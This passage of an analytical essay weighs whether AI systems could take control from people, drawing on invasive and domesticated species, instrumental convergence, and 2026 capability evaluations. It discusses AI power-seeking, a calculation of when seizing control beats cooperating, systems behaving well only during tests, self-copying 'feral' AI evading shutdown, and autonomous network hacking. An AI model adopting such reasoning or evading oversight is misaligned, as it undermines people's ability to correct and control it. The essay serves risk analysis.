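AI systems can also help to design their successors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study of this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

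Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Grace had also warned that a feedback loop need not be fast, since technology has always helped people improve technology. A doubling at one company suggests the loop is now strong enough to measure, but doesn't show how far it will go.

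### Dependence on people

A rat can live on scraps, but an AI system needs electricity, which people can cut off, as well as cooling, repairs and replacement chips. People run nearly all of the industries that provide these. An AI system that destroyed humanity tomorrow would soon stop working unless machines could take over those industries first.

AI systems' dependence on humans makes it harder for them to exterminate humans, but is less of an obstacle to controlling them. Kings depended on farmers for food and on soldiers for protection, and ruled them anyway. Humans can also come to depend on AI systems. If hospitals and banks rely on these systems, switching them off will hurt people too, so a threat to do so will be less believable. An operator can also switch off only the copies it knows about, on machines it controls.

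People can also test an AI system in thousands of simulated situations before releasing it and retrain it if they dislike the results, an advantage no animal has had over a competitor. But they don't fully understand what they are making. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI developers with plant and animal breeders before modern genetics. Those breeders could select the traits they wanted without knowing how inheritance worked, and their crops sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again, as happened with potatoes.

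### How AI systems resemble introduced species

People spread AI systems, much as they carried deer and parrots around the world. They transported parrots partly because they liked clever pets, and companies install AI systems because the systems are capable. The number of animals released was one of the best predictors of whether a species became established, and people are releasing AI systems in very large numbers.

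AI systems resemble competing animals less after release, because an established animal population sustains itself, whereas most AI systems run only because somebody pays for the computers. Boudry and Friederich propose a similar test, whether humans control reproduction, which they take from the study of domestic animals. Farmers decide which cows breed, but most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard cats as only partly domesticated. Animals that escape this control "go feral". An AI system would go feral if it copied itself without supervision, as a computer virus does, and obtained its own computing time and money.

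By that test, AI systems are closer to cattle than to grey squirrels, because people decide how many there are.

A release is harder to reverse when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone can then keep a copy. Nobody can recall those copies, just as Australia could not recall its rabbits, although each copy still needs a computer to run. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want society to prepare defences that do not depend on restricting access to models.

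The number of AI systems also matters in a different way from the number of animals. In the simple model of introductions, every extra pair of animals improved the odds, but identical AI systems are likely to share weaknesses. One security fix might stop every copy, but a method that gets one copy past the safeguards might also work for the rest.

### Whether AI systems would want control

An AI system that could take control might never try. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. On their account, intelligence helps achieve goals but does not supply them. Animals evolved a survival instinct through natural selection, but AI systems did not evolve that way, so they have no such instinct unless people give them one.

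Zador and LeCun use elephants and orangutans as examples. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, whereas males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

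These examples show that a clever animal can care little about rank. But rank within a species is different from control over another species. Loggers, for example, can endanger apes without wanting to dominate them.

A machine might seek power without any drive to dominate. According to the idea of instrumental convergence, some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who expected AIs to have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless people explicitly built them otherwise. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* quotes Russell's version: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Even goals that seem compatible can lead to conflict. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world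 of red cubes would satisfy both, but they might still fight over the energy to make it.

Zador and LeCun don't answer this argument. They define intelligence as the ability to use knowledge and skills to pursue a goal, and a system that is good at pursuing a goal may discover that power would help.

Grace's objection is better, because it concerns how much power would help and how much time and effort it would take to get. Taking over the universe might help someone find romance, but it is so difficult that no one looking for love considers it. Short-term goals give even less reason to seek power. Someone playing a timed chess game should not spend the time acquiring money to invest in better chess. Grace also doubts that useful AI systems must pursue their goals relentlessly. A system might reliably tidy a house because it has many habits that produce a tidy house, without ever looking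 for new ways to do it.

A rough calculation shows when an attempt would be worthwhile. Suppose a system can achieve a share s of its goal by cooperating with people, all of it by taking control, and none of it if it tries and fails. If its chance of success is p, then

trying is better than cooperating only if p > s.

A system that gets 90% of what it wants by cooperating should try to seize power only if it is more than 90% likely to succeed. For a system that gets 5%, a 10% chance would be enough. So a system might start to seek power just because its chances had improved, even though its goal was the same. If so, good behaviour by a weak system is limited evidence about how a stronger one would behave. The calculation assumes that the system compares its options consistently, and Grace thinks developers may have little reason to build systems like that.

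### Wolves, dogs and natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI systems are subject to natural selection. As Boudry and Friederich describe it, his argument relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three, because there are many of them, companies copy some and drop others, and new versions keep features of old ones. He concludes that competition will favour selfish systems that seek power.

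Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders often killed dogs that attacked people, or at least did not breed from them, which produced many meek, obedient breeds. Blind selection produces selfish animals, but when someone does the selecting, the outcome depends on what that person wants. Domesticated animals and machines can still be dangerous, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

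Competition between companies might still push developers towards systems that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to aviation, where airlines competed on safety because passengers cared about it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer over time. They concede that AI regulators have a harder task. A reactor fails in a few well-understood ways, whereas a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in many ways that nobody has listed.

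Boudry and Friederich's comparison of AI systems to dogs has a weakness that Darwin noticed in breeding. In a passage they quote, he wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder can see that a dog bites, but an AI system that recognised a developer's test might behave well only while the test lasted. Boudry and Friederich respond that a system must already have selfish aims to hide them, so deception cannot explain where those aims came from.

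Boudry and Friederich's argument is a good answer to Hendrycks, who tried to explain how selection would produce selfishness. It doesn't answer Omohundro, because instrumental convergence could give a system a reason to hide its aims without any history of selection. Boudry and Friederich leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper. If they are right, people have less reason to fear that market competition will breed power-hungry machines, but machines could still seek power as a means to other goals.

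They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing and reproducing without human control would be a grave danger. In a more recent paper, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They warn that AI able to evolve could be dangerous long before it reached human intelligence. Boudry, who describes the paper in Quillette, thinks such a scenario is further off than they suggest.

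Their warning fits the evidence from animals, since mosquitoes have resisted human control much better than gorillas have. But self-copying programs that nobody could remove might still be only pests, able to do great damage without controlling anyone.

### What AI systems could do in 2026

Direct tests of AI systems are better evidence on premise 4 than any study of crows or guppies. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Such skill at persuasion could plausibly bring power. But a charity donation is a modest request, and the same systems might do much worse with someone who had been warned and had a lot to lose.

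Another measure is the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this "time horizon" is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software, a rate that would increase it roughly tenfold in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

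A model with a 27-hour horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person does in 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that performance drops substantially when assessors judge the work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. Models did worse still on tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

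Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The forecasts for the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time were 33 times as high as the figure in OpenAI's data and 41 times as high as the figure in Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmark tasks. Some real tasks may also be impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are. The gap is still too large to treat METR's figure as the length of an ordinary job that AI can take over.

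An AI system that could break into computers might obtain hardware that people had not given it, which makes this ability especially relevant to a takeover. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network, the hardest the institute had built. The two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The institute had not deliberately left a way in. As recently as April, it had reported the first model to complete its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

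Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, and a setup error had given it a head start. No security team was watching, so the test was more like a very hard puzzle box than a contest with an opponent. It shows that a model can hack a network cheaply under these conditions, but not how it would do against people who noticed the intrusion and responded.

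These results make part of premise 4 much easier to believe than it was when Russell and Bostrom wrote their books. AI systems already outperform skilled people in some abilities that could bring power, but they still seem to lag on open-ended work. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. A takeover would probably be a long, messy project against people who resist, which is closer to the work AI systems do badly.

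### People with tools

Comparing an AI system with an unaided person can exaggerate its advantage. Grace points out that people also have AI tools, so the relevant opponent is a person using the best ones. An AI agent that made art would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using the image generators of late 2022. Defenders can likewise use AI to find security holes in their own networks.

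Grace sees three advantages that an independent agent might keep over someone using tools. There may be no tool with the same abilities, an agent can fit every step of a task to the final goal, and using one's own abilities is smoother than using a tool. The last advantage matters most for quick, minor decisions. Someone good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision can take the time to use a calculator.

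A commenter on Grace's article replies that two AI systems working together should beat a person working with one. If AI is better than people at every part of the job, the person only slows the work down. Two AI systems could well do better in hacking, where the models needed no help. They are less likely to do so in work that depends on judgement, as long as people remain better at it.

Some tasks also leave little room for anyone to improve. No machine can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, and better forks would hardly change how people eat. Weather is so chaotic that AI probably cannot forecast it much further ahead than people can. But in a contest, being slightly better than an opponent can be enough to win. Takeover is a contest, so limits on improvement offer people less protection against it.

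### Starting with fewer resources

Grace also doubts that intelligence outweighs other advantages. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty all help in gaining power, and AI systems may have little of any of these. Trust is a particular problem because even a system that does excellent work is risky to use if nobody can tell what its goals are. People may therefore prefer a slightly worse alternative that they understand.

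Grace notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and that Mensa is not a major political force. Another commenter objects that studies rarely look above 130, and that the richest people may have higher IQs. Even if they do, the comparison covers only small differences between similar minds. Yudkowsky saw the same limitation in Chollet's examples of geniuses.

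Grace asks more generally whether greater intelligence lets someone who starts with fewer resources catch up. Suppose Charlotte is cleverer than David but has only 1% of their combined resources, and his resources grow by 5% a year. The table shows how long she would take to overtake him at different rates of growth in her own resources.

| Charlotte's yearly growth | Time until she has more than David |
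|---|---|
| 5% | Never |
| 7% | About 244 years |
| 20% | About 34 years |
| 100% | About 7 years |

Charlotte overtakes David only if her intelligence makes her resources grow faster than his, and she does so soon only if they grow much faster. The table's figures also hold only if David does nothing to stop her. He could tax her, refuse to trade with her or take what she has, and people would have many years to do the same to an AI system that was gaining on them slowly. If the system could double its resources every year, they might have too little time.

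Kapoor and colleagues argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects, which is a reason to expect slower growth. They accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But while AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They criticise both the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's harshest critics for believing that superintelligence would simply remove such obstacles.

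Slow institutions would do most to restrain an AI system that gained power by consent, because companies could hesitate to use it, officials to approve it and customers to trust it. Slow institutions offer less protection against a system that broke into computers or deceived its operators, because it would not ask for permission. Organisations that take months to repair a known security flaw would even make break-ins easier. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want society to become more resilient, and call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.
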